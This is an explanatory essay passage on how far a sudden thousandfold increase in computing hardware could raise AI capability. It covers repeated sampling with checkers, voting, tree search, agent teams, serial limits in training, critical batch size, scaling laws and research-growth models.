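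In practice p differs from problem to problem, which makes the simple formula too optimistic. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the smaller Llama model's attempts at 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. On average, the model solved a problem 27 per cent of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 per cent of them, but they solved only 61 per cent because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a different model.

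With 10,000 attempts, the smaller Llama model still answered 98 per cent of these problems correctly at least once. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, because only the final answer counted. To check, the researchers read 105 of the model's correct solutions to easier, school-level problems and found valid reasoning in over 90 per cent of them.

### Finding the right answer among the attempts

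Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but using the correct answer also requires finding it among the attempts. Lean, a computer language for formal proofs, has a checker that accepts only valid proofs, but most other checks sometimes accept a wrong answer.

Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones, and p is again 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 198 of them pass too. Only 100 of the 298 passed answers are right, or about 34 per cent, and this share stays the same however many attempts the copies make. If the owner picks one of the passed answers at random, Iyengar gives the probability of ending up with a right one as

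S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

where a is the probability that an attempt is right and passes, s is the probability that an attempt passes at all, and k is the number of attempts. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0298. The ratio a/s is the ceiling, and the rest of the formula describes how fast S approaches it.

| Attempts (p = 1%) | No wrong answers pass | 0.1% of wrong answers pass | 2% of wrong answers pass |
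|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 34% |

The quality of the checker hardly matters with ten attempts, but with 1,000 it matters more than the hardware. Increasing the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,000,000 gains almost nothing in any column.

The ceiling is lower for harder problems. If p, the chance that an attempt is right, is 0.01 per cent, a million attempts produce about 100 right answers. A checker that passes 2 per cent of wrong answers also lets through about 20,000 wrong ones, so only about 0.5 per cent of the passed answers are right. Harder problems therefore need more accurate checks as well as more attempts.

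The 56 per cent result on SWE-bench Lite depends on such a check, because somebody must run the benchmark's own tests to pick out a working repair. A developer with a new fault may have to write suitable tests first. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined what happens when tests are incomplete. They gave models short programming exercises, checked the programs with the original tests, and then ran much more thorough tests to see which of the programs that passed really worked. Weaker models were more likely than stronger ones to produce faulty programs that passed the original tests. In many cases, a weaker model could not match the first attempt of GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even with unlimited attempts.

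Stroebl and colleagues also gave each working program a value of 1 and each faulty one that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A problem that the model has failed to solve several times is probably hard, so an answer that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. If the penalty for a faulty program is greater than the value of a working one, the best number of attempts with a weak model can be zero.

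An owner with plenty of hardware could use some of it to run more checkers. This works if the checkers make different mistakes, but copies of language models often make the same ones. Iyengar found that, on another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight models acting as judges. A majority vote among judges raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On these problems, acceptance of wrong answers rose by the larger factor, so extra judges lowered the ceiling. They did not lower it on a set of difficult science questions.

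### Majority voting

Copies can also choose an answer by voting, which requires no separate checker. They work independently, and the owner takes the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and each copy is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 copies is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding copies lowers its accuracy further. On questions with many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many answers.

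As the number of copies grows, the score from voting approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. A right answer that turns up once in 10,000 attempts adds to coverage but cannot win a vote. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on the MATH benchmark, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They tried to pick out the right answers by voting, by using a second model that scores answers, and by combining the two. All three methods levelled off at around 100 attempts, and the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

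### Tree search

Independent attempts waste a lot of work when one early mistake spoils everything that follows. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and a copy gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 10^30 tries. If something can check each step immediately, the copy needs only two tries per step on average, or about 200 in all. Tree search uses this advantage by generating several possible next steps, estimating how promising each one is, and exploring mainly the best branches.

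In this example, 1,000 copies all try the next step at once, and at least one of them almost always gets it right. They finish in 100 rounds, while a single copy needs 200 tries, so they are only twice as fast. If a copy gets each step right just 1 per cent of the time, a single copy needs about 10,000 tries while a thousand copies still need about 100 rounds, so they are a hundred times as fast. A million copies would not be noticeably faster than a thousand in either case, because the 100 steps still have to happen in order.

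AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, searched through possible continuations using one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate which side was winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that a distributed version with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors won 77 per cent of its games against a version on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors.

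On the Elo scale, which compares the strength of chess and Go players, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The distributed version of AlphaGo won 77 per cent of its games against the single-machine version, which corresponds to a lead of about 210 points. It had 22 times as many graphics processors, so each doubling was worth about 47 points. If that rate continued, a thousandfold increase would be worth about 470 points, and the larger version would win about 94 per cent of the games. This is a large gain for a competitive player. But the single-machine version had already won all but one of about 500 games against other Go programs, so AlphaGo owed most of its lead over them to better software.

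Search has also worked well in Hex, a simpler board game. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) cites data in which Hex programs at every level of training played better with more search, and only programs that searched during play played perfectly. But the paper counts this as a gain from serial computing, because each part of the search uses earlier results to decide where to look. When many processors search one tree at once, some have to choose a branch before the others' results are available, so they duplicate work.

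Running many attempts at once suits games because a program can try out a move instantly and the rules decide who has won. There is no such simulator for planning a business or a scientific project, and every copy of the program may make the same mistake about which steps are promising.

### Teams of agents

In a team, each agent does a different part of the task. A coordinating agent may split up the work and combine the results, or the agents may discuss the work among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tasks. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total token budget as the single agent it was compared with.

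| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

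The average effect across all tasks and designs was close to zero, but it varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. These parts hardly depended on one another, and a coordinator could combine them at the end. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The first two agents were unnecessary, because the recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

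Because the budgets were equal, this experiment is a test of dividing work rather than of adding hardware. Each member of a team had fewer tokens to think with than the single agent. An owner with a thousand times as many processors could give every agent a full budget, which would probably remove some of the losses. But the agents would still have to exchange messages, and these multiply faster than the agents do. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of reasoning turns T that a team of n agents needs:

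T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

A single agent in the study's data took 7.2 turns on average, while the formula predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, or about 22 times as many. In separate tests with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, when using a coordinator, gained little from having more than five.

Their data also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If so, a better model has less to gain from a team on the same task, though it might still gain on harder ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because their full statistical model explains just over a third of the variation in performance, and several of its effects become uncertain once the analysis accounts for the small number of tasks.

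*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams of agents that build web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as teams grew to about eight members, then more as coordination took up more of the work. These figures measure only token use, so they don't show whether larger teams built better applications.

In software repair, results depended heavily on the method. In the 2024 experiments, allowing 250 attempts more than tripled the share of issues that one model could repair, while all four kinds of team in the later study made slightly fewer successful repairs than a single agent. The two studies used different models and sets of issues, and only the first added hardware. Still, a fault in one place in a program leaves little work to divide among a team, whereas many agents can each try to find it, and a test can show which succeeded.

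None of these experiments involved anything like a thousand agents, and better coordination methods could raise the number that can usefully work together. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls such methods "parallelization technology" in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He thinks AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training. But copies of one model also tend to share biases, and Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make copies that differ more from one another than human colleagues do, but says today's copies differ much less than colleagues do.

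### Problems that have to be solved in order

Some problems look sequential but divide easily. One person adding up a million numbers has to do 999,999 additions one after another. A large enough group can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Doubling the list adds only one round.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computing problems need, a problem counts as parallel if it can be solved within two limits. For an input of size N, the number of processors may grow as a fixed power of N, such as N² or N³, but the number of rounds may grow only as a power of the logarithm of N. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no method can solve it within these limits. A standard example is working out the output of an electronic circuit in which each switch depends on the ones before it. Another is predicting the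 positions of many colliding balls, since every collision changes the ones that follow. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in a practical number of steps is inherently serial. Most theorists believe that such problems exist, and the argument depends on that assumption.

One forward pass of a language model goes through a fixed number of layers, so it contains a fixed number of sequential steps. A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. But a thousand copies writing at the same time produce a thousand chains of reasoning of ordinary length, not one chain a thousand times as long. At ten tokens per second, one copy writes about 26 million tokens in a month, however many other copies are running. Engineers can speed up a copy somewhat by spreading it over more chips.

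Longer chains of reasoning seem to help more than additional ones. Liu and colleagues reproduce data on four sets of mathematics problems in which models that reasoned at greater length consistently beat majority votes among shorter answers using the same total number of tokens. On difficult science questions, the gains from voting levelled off, while longer reasoning kept helping until the model ran out of room for more text.

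Parallel hardware can replace sequential work to some extent, but very inefficiently. Many copies can each guess an entire chain of steps instead of working through it in order, and a checker can then examine all the steps at once. The expected number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If a copy guesses each step correctly half the time, a thousandfold increase in copies extends the chain it can handle by about ten steps. If it guesses each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, the same increase adds about 66 steps.

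The theory may understate the gains from parallel computing because it describes the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people meet in practice may be much easier to divide. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and a parallel method may find one quickly. Some very hard problems, such as searching for a secret key by trying every possible one, require an enormous number of calculations that can be divided perfectly among processors. With a thousand times more hardware, the search takes a thousandth of the time, or the same time is enough to find a key about ten binary digits longer.

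The number of sequential steps also matters less than how long each one takes. An ordinary processor can do a billion steps in about a second, but an experiment may take weeks. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Today's engineers could not do this in ten minutes, however many worked on it, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once, which might remove much of the delay that adding engineers could not.

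### What a thousandfold increase buys

Running a thousand times as many copies helps most on tasks where success can be checked easily and accurately. Formal proofs are the clearest example. Breaking into computers is another, because an attack either gains access or fails, though repeated attempts may also alert the defenders. If a copy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is about 10 per cent. The extra copies therefore mostly help with tasks that a single copy already completes once in every few hundred or few thousand attempts.

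On such tasks, extra attempts can help as much as using a better model. In the 2024 experiments, the two Llama models and the DeepSeek model did worse than GPT-4o when each model had one attempt, but with enough attempts their coverage exceeded GPT-4o's first-attempt score on every task they tried. At the prices of the time, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more software issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the cost.

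The gain is much smaller when there is no easy way to check an answer. Running a hundred copies and taking a vote can improve on the answers of a single copy, but going from a thousand copies per question to a million adds almost nothing. Many questions that would matter in a takeoff are hard to check, such as which line of research to pursue or whether a long-term plan will work, because the only reliable test may be to try it and wait. Extra copies could prepare more alternatives and look for mistakes in each, but they would tend to overlook the same mistakes.

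This evidence gives little support to the strong version of premise 2, in which added processors alone take a system from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For a finished model, such a jump looks plausible only in fields where a computer can quickly recognise a right answer, and even there only on problems the model already solves sometimes. The weak version requires only enough gain for the AI to keep improving itself. A computer can time a piece of code in seconds, so a thousand copies of the AI could try a thousand ways of speeding it up and keep the fastest. But to find out whether a new training method produces a better large model, the copies may have to train one.

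## Gains from training on more processors at once

Training a new model takes longer than running more copies of an old one, but the new model may solve problems that the old one almost never solved. The possible sudden increase in computing power is also smaller for training. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI's whole research fleet was about three times the size of the cluster that did its final training runs, and all the AI chips in the world were seven to ten times what OpenAI used. A leading company on its own could therefore quickly scale up a training run by about tenfold at most. A thousandfold increase requires starting small, such as with a new method that its inventors have tried on only a few chips.

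### How a training run uses many processors

In each training update, the processors run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for every parameter. The processors average the gradients from all the text in the batch and change the parameters slightly. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

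Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to share out the work of an update:

- Data parallelism gives several groups of processors a copy of the model each, and each group handles a different part of the batch.
- Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of numbers inside a layer, so that several processors carry out one multiplication together.
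- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors, like stations on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism suits models that send each token to only one of many sub-networks, called experts, which can sit on different processors.

All four methods require processors to exchange data. With data parallelism, every copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter after each batch, or about a trillion numbers for a model with 500 billion parameters. Pipelines also leave processors idle while they wait for work. If P processors form a pipeline and the batch goes through in m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each processor idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. With ten processors, that is 90 per cent of the time for a single piece and 23 per cent for 30 pieces. Newer schedules can remove this waiting if the batch has about twice as many pieces as the pipeline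 has stages.

More processors can make each update larger or faster, but none of these methods lets the updates overlap. Update 1,001 starts from the parameters that update 1,000 produced, so nobody can calculate its gradient in advance. Within an update, the text has to pass through the layers in order, and the error signal then has to pass through them in reverse.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, much as a larger sample gives a more accurate opinion poll. With a very small batch, the gradient is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each update about twice as useful. With a very large batch, a second batch would give nearly the same gradient, so doubling the batch wastes half the work. The critical batch size is roughly where the transition between these two cases occurs.

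McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the progress from one update:

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here ΔL is the reduction in error, ΔL_max is the reduction that an infinitely large batch would give, and B is the batch size. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, measures how much the gradient varies between examples compared with its average size. For a whole run that has to reach a given level of performance, they obtained

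(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of updates, E is the number of training examples, and S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E equals B times S, the cost of any batch size follows directly:

| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to minimum | Data and compute, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
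| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

If a developer training at a tenth of the critical batch size makes the batch a thousand times larger, training takes about one eleventh as many updates but 92 times as much data and compute. A developer already at the critical size can at most halve the number of updates, however many processors they add.

The formula worked reasonably well on eight kinds of task, from recognising images to playing the computer game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) defined the critical size as the largest batch that needs at most 20 per cent more updates than perfect scaling would. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and varied model size and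 the amount of data separately. Ten times as much data raised the critical size about threefold, while a model ten times as large, trained on the same amount of data, raised it by only about 20 per cent.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, used a different training set-up and also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the data. When they went beyond that size, raising the batch for a 610-million-parameter model from 252 to 8,064 passages of text without adding data, the model's final loss (a measure of error) rose from 2.563 to 2.891, even after retuning. They also found that a small model trained on a lot of data can make better use of parallel hardware than a larger model trained on less. With large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat the 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, using less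 time and compute.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the limit more directly. The researchers took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, continued training each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did no noticeable harm. The gradient noise scale had underestimated this limit by several orders of magnitude. As training progressed, the limit rose quickly from near zero, then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, the researchers trained a model to a slightly lower loss with 43 per cent fewer updates.

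It is unclear whether the limit keeps growing in much longer runs. The square-root rule implies that it does, which would let larger runs use more processors. If the limit instead levels off, as it did for OLMo, larger runs would need many more updates. Merrill and colleagues say they do not know whether the growth they observed would produce the square-root rule.

The 2018 formula can also fail altogether when the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, stays constant for most of the run, as is now common. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that under this method a small batch needs less data than a large one to reach an easy target, as the formula predicts, but more to reach a hard one. The paper replaces the critical size with two quantities: the smallest batch that can reach a given loss, and the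 batch that reaches it with the least data. Both rise as the model improves, so more parallelism becomes useful later in the run.

Switching suddenly to larger batches causes difficulties, as Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) found in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They tried 216 rules for adjusting a language model's training settings as the batch grows. The best rule changed with the batch size and was different for image recognition. The best optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates) also depended on batch size. SOAP did best with batches of up to a million tokens but came third at two million. When they made the batch 16 times larger partway through a run, the model fell behind a copy that kept the small batch. Much of the gap came from a few very sensitive combinations of parameters. Keeping small-batch updates for just 768 of about 85 million such combinations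 removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of the gap over the next 8 per cent of training.

Better optimizers may raise the limit on useful batch size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that the Muon optimizer trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model with batches two and three times the usual size and reached a lower loss than the standard method. But *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) finds that on hard learning problems the batch should stay small for most of the run, because the model benefits from the additional updates. None of these changes comes close to making a thousandfold larger batch efficient.

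Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run with 1,000 times as much compute would use a model with about 32 times as many parameters and train it on about 32 times as much data. If the critical batch size follows the square-root rule, it would grow by a factor of only about 5.6, so the run would need about 5.6 times as many updates. Larger models also tend to have more layers, about 2.5 times as many here by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate. Together, these increases would make the sequence of steps that must follow one another about 14 times as long. To finish in the same number of months, the processors would have to complete each step 14 times faster.

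### Limits set by communication and latency

Training runs at the scale of 2024 could have been made faster by using more processors. One matrix multiplication on one chip typically took between one and ten milliseconds, while latency, the unavoidable delay within and between chips, is a few microseconds. Buying more hardware doesn't reduce latency.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use them to calculate the largest possible run. They assume a model with 100 blocks of layers, each of which needs two multiplications in the forward direction and two in reverse. If every multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, an update takes at least

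4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2.2 billion such updates fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model would train on about 9 × 10^15 tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on that many tokens should have about 4 × 10^14 parameters, and the run would use about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. On these assumptions, no larger run could finish in three months, however many chips it used.

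Efficiency would start to fall much earlier because so much data has to move between chips. For three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or roughly 700 times GPT-4's estimated training compute. These figures are rough and depend heavily on batch size. If the critical batch size grows as fast as one published estimate suggests, training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Developers would probably run out of money first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

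These limits hardly restrict a jump made with existing chips. If the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents ran together at 30 per cent of full speed for three months, they would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is only slightly beyond the efficient range. The practical obstacle would be that the chips are in different places and have different owners.

Communication matters more when the goal is to finish an ordinary training run very quickly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula implies that a 500-billion-parameter model, the size estimated above for GPT-4, can use about 97,000 H100s efficiently. That many chips would repeat GPT-4's four-month training in about four days at full speed, or twelve days at 30 per cent of full speed. Beyond that number, ten times as many chips would make the run only about five times as fast. The latency calculation puts the minimum time for the run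 at two and a half hours.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, expects a lower ceiling. Branwen's essay *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* puts it at around a million GPUs (the graphics processors that most AI companies use), after which communication, latency and Amdahl's law remove the benefit of adding more, but it doesn't derive this figure. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP corresponds to 2.5 to 8 million H100 GPUs, depending on how close to full speed they run.

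Gwern also gives a probability of less than 25 per cent that the best training methods will become much more sequential. A new method might need millions or billions of tiny updates, or create each training example only after learning from the last. A run might then be able to use only a few dozen or a hundred of the GPUs in a huge data centre, so a sudden increase in ordinary processors would be almost useless. In Gwern's example, a company with a special chip that performs each step 50 times faster trains a model in half a year, while its rivals would need 25 years.

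### What ten or a thousand times the compute buys

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is higher when it assigned a low probability to the actual next token. Some of this loss is irreducible, because no model can always predict what a person will write. According to the scaling law that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the rest, called the reducible loss, is proportional to C^(−1/6), where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, 10^(−1/6), or 68 per cent, of the reducible loss remains, and with a thousand times, 32 per cent remains.

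Other measurements give slightly smaller gains. Bergsma and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^0.313 + K/D^0.282

where L is the loss, E is now the irreducible part, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and K are constants. When both N and D grow in the best proportion, the two exponents combine into 0.313 × 0.282/(0.313 + 0.282), or about 0.148. Ten times the compute then leaves 71 per cent of the reducible loss, and a thousand times leaves 36 per cent.

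Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With an exponent of 1/6, the loss falls to 1.90 after a tenfold increase in compute and to 1.79 after a thousandfold increase. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 13.5 per cent to 14.9 per cent and then 16.6 per cent. Useful ability does not rise in fixed proportion to the fall in loss, so these small improvements do not rule out a takeoff.

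Long tasks show why. Imagine that a model makes a serious mistake on 1 per cent of the steps in a task, that any such mistake ruins the result, and that mistakes fall in proportion to the reducible loss. Nobody has shown that the last assumption holds, but it makes the arithmetic simple:

| Steps in the task | Success before | After 10 times the compute | After 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
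| 10 | 90% | 93% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 4% |

A user who gives the model ten-step tasks would hardly notice the thousandfold increase. On thousand-step tasks, success becomes about a thousand times more likely, and the model would now usually succeed if given a hundred attempts and a reliable checker. The same smooth fall in error can therefore look negligible or dramatic, depending on the task. Developers can often predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones, but they can't tell from that prediction which tasks the new model will be able to do.

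OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, reportedly used about ten times the initial training compute of GPT-4, so its results give a rough idea of what a tenfold increase did in practice. OpenAI reported that it scored 71 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. But o3-mini, a smaller model also from early 2025 that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 80 per cent. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.5 scored 37 per cent and o3-mini 87 per cent. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon withdrew it from its service for software developers.

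xAI said that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Without extended reasoning, it scored 75 per cent on GPQA, up from 56 per cent for Grok 2. The share of wrong answers fell by 44 per cent from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by 38 per cent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. These drops are somewhat larger than the 32 per cent fall in reducible loss that the scaling law predicts, but the newer models also had different data and better training methods. Both were clear improvements, and neither came close to an abrupt move beyond human ability.

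The effect of compute is harder to isolate in the leading models of 2026. As Cunningham and colleagues noted, companies have published little about training compute since 2024, and they have changed their training methods at the same time. The published experiments use much less compute. Judging by its name, Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 3 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4.

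### The case for steeper returns

The brain is the main evidence that more parallel hardware can produce far greater gains. Brain volume in the human line roughly tripled over about three million years. Neurons did not become much faster, so on this argument the added ability came from parallel hardware alone. If so, a threefold increase was enough to turn an ape that used simple tools into a species that builds nuclear reactors, which suggests that a tenfold larger AI might be very different from its predecessor.

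AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives several reasons for doubt. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or engineering. Earlier species might have been far better at science and engineering if evolution had selected for them, so the gap between apes and humans may exaggerate the effect of brain size. Much of human success may also come from groups, since language lets people accumulate discoveries that no individual could make alone. An AI trained on human writing already has access to those discoveries, so tripling its size would not produce that gain again.

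AI Impacts also objects that if extra hardware were a cheap way to get large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. This has largely happened with language models, for which companies have built clusters costing billions of dollars. The objection fails only if the opportunity appears suddenly, such as when somebody discovers a new algorithm.

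Ryan Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance. One standard deviation would move an average person to about the 84th percentile, and three, the gain from a thousandfold increase, would move them to about the best of 700 people. Going from average to the best of 8 billion people takes a little over six standard deviations, so it would require more than six tenfold increases at this rate.

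Greenblatt can easily imagine the rate rising to between four and six standard deviations per tenfold increase by the time AI reaches human level. He supports this with a guess that a human brain ten times larger, once adapted to its size, would gain about four standard deviations of IQ. At the higher rate, one or two tenfold increases would take AI from the level of an average person to that of the best in the world, though he expects this to take months or perhaps weeks, not days.

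Nobody can test this guess, because no human has a brain anywhere near ten times the normal size. It is also hard to reconcile with the evolutionary argument. At four standard deviations per tenfold increase, a threefold increase would add only about 1.9 standard deviations. People that far below the human average still talk, plan and learn from others in ways that no ape does. Either size has a much larger effect between species than within one, or other changes in the brain were important too. The estimate of one standard deviation is closer to what people have observed in AI, though it is also approximate and combines the effects of better algorithms and more hardware.

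Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for AI safety, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. He expects someone to find a different learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that needs relatively little compute. Such an algorithm seems possible because the brain learns and reasons with so much less power than a data centre. If someone found it soon, millions of existing chips could run it, and its inventors might go from an unimpressive program to superintelligence with little warning. The usual scaling laws would not predict its gains from more compute, because they describe a different kind of program.

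Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance to the most extreme version of this, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. First versions of a technology usually work badly, and he expects developers to achieve new abilities with a lot of compute before they learn to do the same with less. He also thinks the huge investment in AI is modest evidence against Byrnes's view, since such investment is more likely if progress is gradual. He considers a smaller surprise more likely. He gives about a 10 per cent chance that a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute, will happen before AI can fully automate AI research.

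AI Impacts considers a related argument, that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. It replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, yet large discontinuities are rare in the history of technology. Byrnes may still be right, but this record gives little reason to think so. Even if he is right about the algorithm, it might learn as people do, through a long series of experiences that build on earlier ones. In that case, a million processors could run many copies of the finished system but would do little to speed up its training.

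A new algorithm can make existing parallel chips far more useful. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, did this for language. Recurrent networks, which researchers had mostly used for language before, process a passage one token at a time, so training on 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps that must run in order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which processes all 1,000 tokens at once during training. The number of steps that must run in order depends on the number of layers, not on the length of the passage.

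The gain in ability was gradual. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier systems. This improvement was not a sudden jump to general language abilities, which became widely apparent with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with more than 10,000 times as much compute as the 2017 model. Developers spent the three years in between building larger models, collecting data and persuading investors to pay for more hardware.

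A similar discovery now could be scaled up faster, because million-chip clusters already exist. Its inventors could go from eight GPUs to 100,000 as soon as a large company lent them the machines, and a training run would then take weeks. But they would still have to write software that keeps so many chips busy, gather suitable data and find training settings that work at the new size.

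## Gains from many AI researchers working at once

The owner of a million processors can also use them to run many copies of an AI researcher. The copies would plan experiments, write the code and look for better algorithms, which could in turn improve the copies themselves. The weak version of premise 2 depends on this feedback. By the earlier estimates, a large developer could perhaps run a hundred times as many research agents as it does now. How much faster AI would improve depends on how well research divides among many workers, and on whether improvements keep coming after the easiest ones have been found.

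### The research-growth model

Most work on this subject adapts a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β) × R^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, which researchers usually measure by how little compute a program needs for a given result. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves, and c is a constant. R is research effort, the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for skill.

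The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, describes the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but Trammell points out that two teams that write the same paper have produced only one idea.

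The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of gains AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and adopting the Chinchilla rule. The next gain will probably take more work to find.

Suppose research effort rises 100-fold overnight. If λ is 0.5, progress speeds up tenfold, since 100^0.5 is 10. If λ is 0.3, it speeds up about fourfold.

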